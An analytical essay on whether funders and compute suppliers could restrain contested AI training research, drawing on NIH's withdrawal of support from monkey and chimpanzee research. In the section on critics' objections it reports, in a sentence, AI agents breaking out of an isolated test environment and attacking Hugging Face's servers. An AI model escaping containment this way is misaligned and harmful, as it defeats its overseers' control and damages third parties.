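# Whether Funders and Compute Suppliers Can Restrain Contested AI Training Research

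## Who pays for AI training and who supplies the computers

A funder can stop research without any change in the law. If a public agency rejects an application or declines to renew a grant, the work ends unless the researchers find money elsewhere. Funders have done this to contested research, from virology to experiments on chimpanzees. Contested research here means lawful work that a substantial body of critics wants stopped, delayed or changed because they think it dangerous or wrong. Some writers on AI policy now propose a similar role for the companies that supply AI developers with computing power, or "compute". Whether funders or suppliers could restrain AI research in this way depends first on who pays to train AI models, who owns the computers, and how easily a developer could replace a funder or supplier that withdrew.

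### What a training run is and what it uses up

A model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the parameters. The computer gives the model a piece of data, such as a passage of text with the next word withheld, and measures how far the model's prediction is from the right answer. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In later stages, the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to good results. The whole process is called a training run. The computation done each time somebody uses the finished model is called inference.

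Researchers usually measure the size of a training run by the number of calculations it uses. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on long-run global trends, estimates about 940 septillion calculations (9.4 × 10²⁶) for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. That is the highest estimate for any model in the underlying database, which the research nonprofit Epoch AI maintains. The number of calculations used to train notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. About half of the notable models have no estimate, and many of those are among the newest leading models, so a larger run may already have taken place.

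PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Astra's training as the company's first run on more than 100,000 graphics processing units, or GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. If 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations were divided evenly among 100,000 chips, each would perform 9.4 × 10²¹. At a steady 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, a rate assumed here only for illustration, that would take about 109 days. A run on this scale therefore occupies a very large machine for weeks or months, which leaves the machine's owner some time to notice it and act.

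Before the final training run, researchers test methods in smaller experiments. Epoch AI put OpenAI's total spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). To halt only one training run, a supplier would have to distinguish it from all this other activity.

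OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts of electricity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

### From the chip to the model

A large training run depends on four kinds of company: chip designers, chip manufacturers, cloud providers and AI developers. Nvidia is the most important designer, and Epoch AI estimates that its chips make up most of the world's AI compute. Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei also design AI chips. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the AI chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Cloud providers buy chips by the hundred thousand, install them in data centres and rent out access to them. Developers train the models.

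Data-centre ownership is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some developers depend on these owners far more than others. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The unit is the H100, an Nvidia chip used as a common measure of computing power.

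| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents, median) | 90% range | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent company's |
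| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its parent company's |

A cloud provider that objected to a company's research could therefore inconvenience OpenAI or Anthropic, but could do little to hinder Google, which holds more AI compute than anyone else. Google owns its data centers and mostly uses chips it designed itself, so the chip manufacturer is the only outside supplier that could still refuse. Meta and SpaceX also have large fleets of their own, but they need chips designed by other companies. Meta buys outside computing power as well. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), from the investor newsletter AIStockWire, puts Meta's signed contracts at $65.2 billion at face value. SpaceX has begun renting spare capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its competitors.

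### Where the money comes from

Much of the money for AI training now comes from customers. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), which draws on the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. Over the same six months, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving its existing models, so sales more than covered both. Sales also exceeded compute and infrastructure costs in the third quarter. The Yicai article *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶* (吕, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion for that quarter, and *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts the costs at nearly $10 billion. The equivalent cost for all of 2023 was $433 million.

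OpenAI relies more on outside capital than Anthropic does. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its revenue in August at just over $40 billion a year. By the end of September, the rate was close to $50 billion. These annual rates are extrapolated from recent sales, and because sales are rising, revenue for the full year will be lower. The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the whole price of what Amazon and Google sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

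Investors have so far filled the gap without much trouble. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of about $852 billion, and news reports in November said it had raised another $11 billion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares to the public the same month, a record that passed the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Even Google, which can draw on its advertising business, planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), counted $141 billion that Anthropic had raised before the listing, of which it still had $131 billion. At the third-quarter rate of compute spending, that $131 billion would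 last more than three years without any sales, although the rate has been rising about fourfold a year.

An investor could try to stop research it dislikes by using its power as a shareholder, but Anthropic's investors have limited power of this kind. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which also supply Anthropic, among its backers. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares with almost no votes. A company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects a majority of the board. The trust could in principle object to a training run, but Amazon would have to object as a supplier.

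Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, thinks finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth, based on Anthropic's build-out. 吕 describes signs that money could run short: a proposed loan to buy Google chips for Anthropic at a yield above 10%, a fall of about 16% in a fund of semiconductor shares within October, and a warning from the hedge-fund manager Ken Griffin that investors are almost certainly in a bubble. A slump might well shrink training runs because investors doubted their returns, whatever they thought of the research. But a developer short of cash would also have to listen more carefully to anyone still willing to fund it.

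The contracts for computing power are larger than the investments and extend years into the future. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed commitments from OpenAI and $671.5 billion from Anthropic. These face values include optional maximums, so they overstate what the companies are certain to spend. Kahn's narrower count for Anthropic is $475 billion in cloud purchases, or $750 billion with chip leases. The division of this business among suppliers matters more here than the totals. Oracle and Microsoft each have about $300 billion of it, and Amazon has $248 billion. Anthropic alone buys from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda.

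AI developers and their compute suppliers depend on each other. All of Oracle's share in the tally comes from one customer, OpenAI. Anthropic has $441.7 billion in non-cancellable commitments, and its minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require it to pay whether or not it uses the machines. It can end any of these three deals if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. A supplier that cut Anthropic off on ethical grounds, without a contract clause permitting it, would risk committing such a breach and losing tens of billions of dollars. In the short term, the cutoff might still badly delay a training run, since few other suppliers are likely to have hundreds of thousands of idle chips.

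A university project has no customers or shareholders to fall back on. If a group trained a model on 64 chips for 30 days, at the rate assumed above, it would perform about 1.7 × 10²³ calculations, less than 1/5,000 of what Astra's training required. The group would apply to a public agency for salaries and equipment, then request time on a publicly funded computer or free credits from a cloud company. If the agency declined and the credits lapsed, the project would end or, at best, wait a year for the next round of applications. The laboratories in the classic cases of funder power were much closer to this position than to OpenAI's.

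### What critics object to

Some critics of AI research fear what the models will be able to do, and developers now supply much of the evidence for that fear. OpenAI rates its models against its own danger thresholds, and in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, it placed the model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Experts who tested the model without its safeguards found that it could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choosing inside well-defended web browsers. OpenAI's response is to release the model with restrictions and monitoring, but this does not fully answer the objection, because a model can do damage before it is released. PC Gamer noted that weeks before Astra's launch, a group of AI agents had broken out of an isolated test environment at OpenAI and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Critics who worry about such events have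 reason to target the training and testing of models as well as their sale.

The pace of AI development is another concern. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems are taking over more of the work of building their successors. It also points to a call by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for developers to coordinate the pace of frontier work. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. If that reading is right, even a developer sympathetic to the critics is waiting for an outside party to get all developers to slow down together.

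A different objection is that some experiments might create systems that can suffer. In *Artificial suffering*, the philosopher Metzinger (2021) demanded a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He calls the target "synthetic phenomenology", meaning conscious experience in a system that did not arise by ordinary biological reproduction. He meant the date as provisional, since better evidence might justify lifting the ban sooner, extending it, or allowing some kinds of conscious system and not others.

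Metzinger argues that the research should stop because we should not risk a new explosion of suffering until we understand consciousness and suffering far better. We have no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies across different kinds of hardware, so nobody can calculate the risk. He considers it wrong to take such a large risk when it cannot be calculated. In his view, a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions: it has conscious experience, it has a model of itself, some of its states are bad for it, and it cannot recognise the self-model as a model, so it experiences the bad states as its own.

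In *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, the philosopher Krzanowski (2024) replies that Metzinger's argument does not justify a moratorium. According to him, Metzinger first assumes that imaginary conscious machines would have the same capacities as humans and animals, which we know to suffer, and then moves from these imaginary machines to real ones that somebody might build. Krzanowski calls both steps category errors, like saying that the number two is blue. He accepts that philosophers may speculate in this way, but argues that speculation cannot support a demand that an industry stop work. He does accept Metzinger's paper as a general warning against uncontrolled AI development.

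The reply seems to me stronger against the claim that conscious machines will suffer, which Metzinger does not need to prove. The lack of any such machine to examine would be a serious gap in the case for that claim. But Krzanowski himself presents Metzinger as assuming only that no one can calculate the risk, and a speculative possibility is not necessarily small. The moratorium has a more practical weakness, because a funder asked to refuse research that "knowingly risks" consciousness would need some way to recognise it. Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, grants that the field still has no widely accepted theory of consciousness. Depending on how strictly the rule is read, it might cover every large training run or none. In the same article he endorses an argument by Jeff Sebo and Robert Long that the chance of some AI system being conscious by 2030 is well above one in a thousand,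 high enough in their view to count in decisions. Yet he now considers the most immediate danger to be that people will come to believe in conscious machines without scientific evidence.

### What a funder or supplier can do

Someone who provides money or computing time, and who shares one of these objections, has six main levers.

- Refusing in advance: the provider turns down an applicant or customer before the work begins.
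- Attaching conditions: the provider supports only those who accept certain requirements, such as a safety test or an ethics review.
- Releasing money in stages: the provider divides the support into parts and hands over each part only when reviewers have approved the work so far, at a checkpoint known as a stage gate.
- Suspending: the provider stops support for a time, with the possibility of resuming it.
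- Terminating: the provider ends support for good before its agreed term is up.
- Reporting: the supplier tells a regulator who a customer is or what the customer is doing, and the regulator decides whether to act.

Funders and suppliers differ in which levers they can use. A public agency that pays a grant in yearly instalments can use any of the first five. A shareholder who has already handed over the money cannot suspend it, and has to wait until the company seeks more. A chip company is in much the same position, because chips sold in an ordinary sale keep working even if the seller later objects to the buyer. Cloud providers keep the machines in their own buildings and can cut off a customer's access. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that they can also see, from bills and basic technical data, roughly how much computing a customer has used and probably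 whether it was for training. Proposals for know-your-customer rules, which would require suppliers to verify who their customers are, build on these abilities.

All six differ from making the work illegal. When an agency withdraws a grant, the researcher can legally continue and look for funding from a foundation, a company or another country. A legal ban applies to everyone in the jurisdiction, however rich, and the state can punish those who ignore it. Metzinger asked for a ban. A funder who agreed with him would not have to wait for a parliament before refusing to pay for the research he had in mind, but the refusal would not affect a developer with its own revenue and data centres.

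A government can also combine the two by leaving the research legal but forbidding others to supply it. Export controls on chips work this way. They bind the seller, but a buyer abroad who gets the same chips elsewhere may break no law of its own country by training on them. Heim and colleagues would go further and have cloud providers cut off developers who violate AI regulations. The provider's own view of the research would then hardly matter, because the state would decide when to withhold service.

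## Two monkey laboratories that lost NIH support

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, withdrew its support from a University of Pennsylvania monkey laboratory in 1985 and announced in 2015 that it would close one of its own. Both laboratories had passed scientific review, and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), an animal-rights group, had campaigned against both. The government said it withdrew support from the Pennsylvania laboratory because of how the animals there were treated, and that it was closing the NIH laboratory to save money.

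### The Pennsylvania baboon experiments

The university's Head Injury Clinical Research Laboratory received about $1 million a year in federal money. Its researchers used a machine that flipped a baboon's head forward to reproduce the injuries people suffer in car accidents, Kronholm (1985) reported for the Associated Press in *Animal research*. The university's president, Sheldon Hackney, defended the work in a letter to Senator Lowell Weicker, printed in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac (1985). He wrote that severe head injury killed four out of ten victims and that doctors needed to know exactly how the damage occurs before they could treat it. The researchers used primates because primate brains are the most like ours.

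Over the Memorial Day weekend of 1984, members of the Animal Liberation Front, a radical group, broke into the laboratory. They destroyed equipment and records and took about 60 hours of videotape the researchers had made of their experiments. PETA soon announced that it had copies, and cut them into a 24-minute film. According to PETA's *Ivy League Scientist Pummeled Pigs’ Brains and Likely Falsified Data*, the film shows experimenters admitting that an animal is not properly anaesthetised and continuing to cut into its head. Hackney objected that such a short selection could not represent the research fairly, and complained that PETA would not return the tapes. His objection became much weaker when government and outside experts watched more than 60 hours of tape and still found serious faults.

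Critics had also pressed the university directly. Members of its law school asked for a discussion of the experiments, which the University of Pennsylvania Almanac published in February as *Dialogue on Animal Research* (1985). That month, NIH peer reviewers, the scientists who judge the merit of research for the agency, again recommended funding the project. By May, Hackney had appointed a committee of faculty and outsiders to examine the laboratory, but NIH was still funding the project.

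On Monday 15 July 1985, about 70 demonstrators occupied four offices on the eighth floor of the main NIH building near Washington. Supporters held candlelight vigils outside. The sit-in ended on Thursday, when Margaret Heckler, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, ordered the NIH to suspend the project's funding.

In her statement, Heckler cited a preliminary report that NIH investigators had given her that morning, and did not mention the protest. The agency's director, James Wyngaarden, said the report showed a "material failure to comply" with federal policy on laboratory animals. According to Stars and Stripes' *Funding for head injury research on animals suspended after protest* (1985), NIH spokesman Storm Whaley said the report had been due in mid-July anyway, but would probably have arrived later without the sit-in. If he was right, the protest only sped up a decision that was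 already close. The tapes probably mattered more, since the university could say that earlier inspections of the laboratory had found no problems.

Heckler extended the suspension on 4 October. The Cancer Letter's *AIDS Concepts Totaling $13 Million Approved by DCT Board*, an issue of a newsletter on federal cancer research, lists the investigators' findings:

- The staff managed anaesthesia and pain relief inadequately.
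- They operated on animals that were meant to survive in a room not equipped for sterile surgery, and without sterile technique.
- They did not keep the laboratory clean, and ate, drank or smoked during experiments.
- Poorly trained assistants carried out important procedures, and no qualified scientist directly supervised the experiments.
- Health records were inadequate, and the veterinarian had too little say in the choice of drugs.

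These are all complaints about how the laboratory did its work. The activists thought it wrong to injure baboons at all, but the NIH did not adopt that view. The university could get the money back if it obtained approval for all its animal facilities under stricter rules, proved that it had corrected the bad practices, and resolved separate charges from the Department of Agriculture. For five years after any restart, it would also have to send the NIH videotapes of all the research every three months.

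The NIH also told the university to review all of its NIH-funded animal research, and warned that it could lose other grants if there were further violations. The university might have found another million dollars for one laboratory, but replacing all of those grants would have been much harder.

PETA writes that the government cut off all funding for the baboon experiment. The university continued head-injury research on other animals, including pigs, and kept receiving federal support for its animal research. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that the university later repaid nearly $1.7 million in grants used by one researcher, after its own committee concluded that some of his experiments had never taken place.

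### Stephen Suomi's laboratory inside the NIH

Stephen Suomi, a psychologist, studied how genes and early experience together shape infant development. He had trained under Harry Harlow, who became notorious for isolating infant monkeys in steel cages. NIH Record (1984), the agency's staff newspaper, describes the opening of Suomi's facility at Poolesville, Maryland, a joint project of two NIH institutes. The NIH therefore employed Suomi, owned the buildings and paid for the experiments.

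In some of these experiments, Suomi's team took rhesus monkeys from their mothers at birth, startled them with loud noises and performed spinal taps on them. PETA (2014) put one project's cost at $907,723 in 2013 and about $7.8 million since 2007. BuzzFeed News' *After Year-Long Controversy, Federal Lab Stops Baby Monkey Experiments* puts the whole laboratory's cost at $10 million over seven years.

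This time PETA got its footage legally, obtaining more than 550 hours of video and 100 photographs through Freedom of Information Act requests. The primatologist Jane Goodall raised the matter with the NIH's director, Francis Collins, in spring 2014, and PETA met one of his deputies that summer. When the talks failed, PETA published footage on 8 September. Protests, advertisements and letters to the neighbours of Collins and Suomi followed.

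Constantine Stratakis, the scientific director of Suomi's institute, replied that the published videos dated from 2008 and showed an experiment in which the infants stayed with their mothers. Scientific American's *NIH Modifies but Still Defends Experiments on Monkeys* reports that Suomi had supplied the monkeys but had not run the experiment. Stratakis fairly criticized the videos as evidence about Suomi's own work, but he did not answer the objection to maternal separation, which the NIH agreed Suomi was studying.

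The NIH's animal-welfare office opened an investigation the day after the videos appeared. On 22 December, four members of Congress asked Collins to have bioethicists review the experiments. Touch the Future's *Congressional Inquiry on primate maternal-infant separation research* reproduces part of their letter, which calls the project "taxpayer-funded" in its first sentence.

Collins declined in January 2015. In his replies, published by the NIH (2015), he explained that the agency's bioethics department dealt with research on humans and that the animal-welfare office was the right body to investigate. The investigation had upheld the laboratory's classification of its experiments as causing no more than slight or momentary pain or distress. Even so, Suomi's team would stop doing spinal taps and recording newborns' brain activity, and would draw less blood. Collins said the research no longer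 needed these procedures.

PETA complained that the NIH had checked whether the experiments followed the rules, but not whether they were ethical. That is mostly right, although NICHD's animal-care committee did consider whether the work was relevant to human health and the good of society. In its memo, NICHD (2014) referred to an outside scientific panel's review of Suomi's programme in November 2012. The bioethicists the members of Congress wanted would have given a second opinion.

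On 11 December 2015, the NIH announced that it would phase out live-monkey research at the laboratory. Suomi could go on analysing his data and stored tissue. The institute planned to move about 300 monkeys to other facilities over three years.

### Why the Suomi laboratory closed

Stratakis called the closure a purely financial decision, and a spokesman for the institute denied that the controversy played a part. CBS News' *NIH to stop baby monkey experiments* quotes a statement attributing the closure to "internal programmatic priorities" and a wish for efficiency. Speaking of Research's *Announcement About NIH Monkey Research Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2015), from a group that defends animal research, adds that the institute had been planning the change for some time. The building was old, and Suomi, at 69, would eventually retire.

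PETA's *NIH Ending Baby Monkey Experiments* credits the group's own yearlong campaign. It says the announcement came as PETA was about to release more videos and emails. It also quotes Representative Lucille Roybal-Allard, who had led the congressional request, as saying she was proud to have helped stop the experiments.

Internal emails complicate both accounts. Brown (2025), in *‘Go Dark’*, reports that PETA obtained 246 pages of them through a lawsuit. They cover April to July 2014, before the public campaign began. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation's *Ex-NIH Director Concealed Problems With ‘Pointless’ Baby Monkey Abuse Studies* quotes them at length. Collins wrote that he was "pretty troubled" by the video. A scientist he consulted told him that Suomi's studies had no truly significant practical impact on human life. Collins's deputy Kathy Hudson reported that Tom Insel,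 the head of another NIH institute, had called the work "third rate" and thought it was time for Suomi to retire. But Hudson also wrote "We don't negotiate" and warned Collins that anything they did would set a precedent for all NIH research.

The NIH might have closed the laboratory without any campaign, because some senior scientists already had a low opinion of the research. PETA's involvement might even have kept it open longer, by making officials reluctant to appear to give in. The emails stop 17 months before the announcement, so they don't show how the campaign affected the closure. Even if the financial explanation is true, the campaign could still have mattered, because an institute that has to cut something may well choose the laboratory that brings it angry letters from Congress. The link between the campaign and the earlier changes is much clearer, because Collins wrote that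 the investigation into the allegations had led to those changes.

### Why the protesters went to the funder

The Pennsylvania activists also had a university to protest against, but the funder could do more. *Monkey Labs Get Fed Fines* (Ma, 1985) reports that the university agreed in November 1985 to pay a $4,000 fine to settle the Department of Agriculture's animal-welfare charges. The suspended grant was worth about 250 times as much each year. Humane care of the animals was a condition of the grant, so the NIH could suspend it after a preliminary report of violations, without a court finding that anyone had broken the law.

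Public funding also gave citizens with no connection to the university grounds to object to its experiments, because they were helping to pay for them. They could take the objection to a member of Congress, who votes on the NIH's budget. The actor James Cromwell used this argument at a congressional briefing on Suomi's work in January 2015. A scientist who also took part recalled for New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) that Cromwell said the experiments "do not deserve the support of this Congress or the American people".

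Many scientists think this kind of pressure is dangerous. Hackney described the activists as a small and vocal minority trying to impose its will on a society that had chosen to support medical research. He pointed out that NIH peer reviewers considered the project exceptionally worthy of support. Thirty years later, the American Psychological Association (2015) wrote to one of the four members of Congress to defend Suomi against what it called a sustained campaign. A month earlier, in a letter that was not about Suomi, the Coalition to Promote Research (2014) had told the Senate that Congress should check that an agency spends its money on its mission, but that the scientific process should choose the projects.

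The objection is weak against the Pennsylvania suspension. Reviewers who judge a proposal's scientific merit cannot see whether the staff smoke during experiments, so the NIH could accept their opinion of the science and still suspend the funding. The objection is stronger in Suomi's case, because the investigation found that his experiments were correctly classified and an outside panel had reviewed his programme. If the campaign did close the laboratory, it overrode that process. But Suomi's peers disagreed about the value of his work, and the review had gaps that the NIH tried to fix. Collins announced that the institute's outside reviewers would now also comment on the choice of species and the number of animals, which the institute had previously handled separately.

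### What the two decisions left in place

Each decision concerned one laboratory. The NIH had faulted the Pennsylvania team's conduct and cited the cost of Suomi's facility, and neither reason disqualified other laboratories from doing similar experiments. The NIH's decision to retire its research chimpanzees, announced a few weeks before the Suomi closure, was much broader.

The American Society of Primatologists (2021) regretted the closure of Suomi's laboratory because it would curtail research on normal ageing and animal welfare as well as on infant development. Other NIH scientists continued to experiment on monkeys. More than two dozen members of Congress supported PETA's request to send Suomi's monkeys to sanctuaries, but the plan was to transfer the animals to other facilities.

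In a spending law signed that December, Congress asked the NIH to review its ethics policies on primate research as a whole (Pollard-Post, 2015, *Congress Puts Cruel Monkey Experiments Under the Microscope*). The NIH held a workshop on the "continued responsible oversight" of such research (NIH, 2016) and kept funding it.

Some of the later research also involved separating infants from their mothers. Harvard Law School's Animal Law and Policy Program asked the NIH to stop funding a Harvard Medical School laboratory that had raised infant macaques without letting them see faces, in some cases by sewing their eyes shut. More than 380 scientists, doctors and academics supported the request. According to The Hill's *Bipartisan lawmakers ask NIH for information on ‘disturbing’ studies on monkeys*, members of Congress questioned experiments on monkeys' brains at another NIH institute and asked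 again whether taxpayers should pay for them.

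## How the NIH ended its research on chimpanzees

The NIH phased out its biomedical research on chimpanzees between December 2011 and November 2015, and the policy applied to every laboratory it funded. No law required this. Members of Congress had introduced bills to ban experiments on great apes every year from 2008 to 2011, but none had passed when the agency began to act. The NIH could go further than most funders because it owned many of the animals.

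### Why the NIH owned so many chimpanzees

American laboratories once held about 1,800 chimpanzees, according to *Evolving Ethics*, a history by the animal-welfare group WellBeing International. After an international treaty restricted imports of wild chimpanzees in 1975, a federal committee estimated that research would need about 700 animals a year, and a national breeding plan followed in 1982. Scientists also expected to need chimpanzees for AIDS research, but later studies showed that HIV does not cause AIDS in them. The programme had bred too many animals, and lifetime care for each would cost $300,000 to $500,000. The NIH stopped breeding chimpanzees in 1995.

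*Council of Councils Working Group on the Use of Chimpanzees*, an NIH advisory report from January 2013, counts 670 chimpanzees that the agency owned or supported in October 2012. NIH owned 579 of them, and the other 91 belonged to the Southwest National Primate Research Center in San Antonio, Texas. Of the 670, 451 were in research or available for it, and the rest were retired or about to be.

The events that led to the end of the research began in 2010, when the NIH decided to save $2 million a year by moving its colony at Alamogordo, on an air force base in New Mexico, to the San Antonio centre. The move would also make the animals available for experiments again, because an agreement with the Air Force ruled out invasive research at Alamogordo. Animal-rights activists and primate experts wanted the chimpanzees to retire instead. New Mexico's governor, Bill Richardson, objected to closing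 a facility that employed about 35 people.

That December, three senators asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to examine whether medical research still needed chimpanzees. The same month, the NIH commissioned a study from the Institute of Medicine, the Academies' health arm, and soon suspended the move.

### What counts as a necessary experiment

The NIH had asked the committee about scientific necessity, and neither ethics nor cost was part of its task. The members agreed to ignore cost, but decided that they could not judge necessity without considering ethics. In the Institute of Medicine's *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (2011), they argued that experiments on an animal so closely related to humans need a stronger justification than experiments on other species. They did not try to settle whether such experiments are ever right. Instead,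 they recommended that the NIH support biomedical research on chimpanzees only if it met three criteria:

- No other suitable model is available, such as another animal or cells grown in a laboratory.
- Researchers could not ethically do the experiment on people.
- Forgoing the experiment would significantly slow or prevent important advances against life-threatening or debilitating conditions.

Studies of behaviour and comparative genomics, which compares the DNA of different species, had to meet a different standard. They had to offer insight that researchers could not get any other way, cause as little pain and distress as possible, and use only animals that took part willingly. Under both standards, the chimpanzees had to live in "ethologically appropriate" surroundings, which the NIH's advisers later defined as those that promote the full range of natural chimpanzee behaviour. Research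 on stored samples was exempt.

These criteria put the burden of proof on researchers, who had to show with data why each alternative to chimpanzees would fail. Some drugs, for example, work only after the body converts them into an active form. If monkeys cannot make the conversion, they are unsuitable for testing whether the active form is toxic. It was not enough to say that chimpanzees resemble humans, that other scientists had used them to test similar drugs, or that monkeys were scarce or expensive.

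The committee concluded that most current biomedical use of chimpanzees was unnecessary. It made an exception for a few antibody treatments already in development, and acknowledged that a new disease might one day require chimpanzees. The members split evenly on a vaccine to prevent hepatitis C. They disagreed about whether researchers needed to test a vaccine by deliberately exposing chimpanzees to the virus, and about how much such tests would speed up the work. This left an important gap in the findings, because hepatitis was the largest field of NIH chimpanzee research, with 44 of the 110 projects funded from 2001 to 2010.

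### From a funding pause to a reserve of 50

Francis Collins accepted the committee's recommendations on behalf of the NIH on 15 December 2011, the day the committee published them. Six days later, the NIH (2011) announced that it would fund no new or renewed projects involving chimpanzees until it had a policy for applying the criteria. Researchers with current grants could continue, but could not ask for extra money for chimpanzee work. Peer reviewers would finish judging the applications they already had, and the agency would then hold those applications without a decision.

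The pause cost the NIH little. Of its more than 94,000 active projects in 2011, only 53 used chimpanzees.

In February 2012, the NIH appointed a working group with experts in chimpanzee behaviour, veterinary medicine, infectious disease and ethics. The group reviewed 30 current projects, some of which paid only for the animals' housing and care.

| Type of project | Reviewed | End | Continue, at least in part |
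|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Behaviour and comparative genomics | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Colony housing and care | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 30 | 12 | 18 |

The group recommended ending six biomedical projects, which used 81 of the 93 chimpanzees in that category. It also recommended ending part of a seventh and the research components of three colony projects. Almost all the remaining projects received only conditional approval, which let them run to the end of their current funding period without an extension. The rejected projects were to wind down gradually so that researchers would not lose the value of work they had already done.

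The group estimated that future research would need about 50 chimpanzees. It saw no compelling reason to keep a large reserve for epidemics, since researchers had made progress even against Ebola by studying smaller animals. An outbreak of a very dangerous new disease might in theory require chimpanzees, but no American laboratory with the highest level of biological containment could house them.

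More than 12,500 people commented on the group's proposals. Many wanted the NIH to keep no chimpanzees, while some supporters of the research asked for 200. Several warned that hepatitis C researchers had no good substitute for chimpanzees, because cell cultures cannot show whether a vaccine works and the available mice lacked a normal immune system. NIH's *Announcement of Agency Decision* (2013) summarises these comments and sets out the policy that Collins announced that June. The agency would keep about 50 chimpanzees, not breed them, and review the need for them at least every five years. It gave hepatitis C as an example of research that might still justify their use.

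The NIH expected to retire about 310 of the 360 research chimpanzees it owned, according to Scientific American's *NIH Will Curb Research on Chimps*. Projects using the remaining animals would have to pass ordinary scientific review, and then a separate panel that included members of the public would judge whether they met the committee's criteria. The panel could only advise, because federal law leaves funding decisions to the NIH.

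The NIH rejected one of the most expensive proposals, a minimum of 1,000 square feet of living space for each chimpanzee. Some commenters had suspected that the rule was meant to set a standard no laboratory could meet. The NIH found too little scientific evidence for the figure and worried about construction costs.

### Why the NIH gave up the last 50

On 17 November 2015, the NIH (2015) published a statement by Collins that the agency would no longer keep a colony of chimpanzees for research and that all the chimpanzees it owned could now retire. He said the agency decided this because scientists had almost stopped asking to use chimpanzees and because captive chimpanzees were now classified as endangered under US law.

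Demand for chimpanzee research had fallen, partly because of the NIH's own actions. Scientific American's *NIH to Retire All Research Chimpanzees* reports that the agency had received only one application to use chimpanzees since 2013, and that the applicant withdrew it. Collins told Nature, which first published the article, that the need for the research had "essentially shrunk to zero". But the NIH had refused new applications in 2011 and then added an extra review, and scientists could see that it wanted to move away from the research. Some may have had a good use for chimpanzees and decided that applying was not worth the trouble.

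Restrictions probably don't explain all of the decline, though. The Institute of Medicine committee had already found in 2011 that companies' use of chimpanzees appeared to be limited and falling. It attributed the decreasing scientific need for chimpanzees to better alternatives, including genetically modified mice, cell cultures and computer models.

The endangered-species decision came from another agency, the Fish and Wildlife Service. Wild chimpanzees had been listed as endangered since 1990, but captive ones had a weaker status. Akst reports in *Captive Chimps Endangered, Too* that this was the only such split in the history of the Endangered Species Act, and that it was originally meant to let the NIH fund medical experiments. In 2010, a coalition that included the Jane Goodall Institute petitioned to end the split. The agency agreed in June 2015, and the change took effect on 14 September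 (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2015).

From then on, researchers needed a permit for any experiment that might harm a chimpanzee. The service would grant permits only for scientific work that benefited the species in the wild or for efforts to help chimpanzees breed or survive. It also promised to work with scientists to permit biomedical research that had to use chimpanzees, but did not explain how a study meant to help humans would qualify. By November, nobody had applied for a permit.

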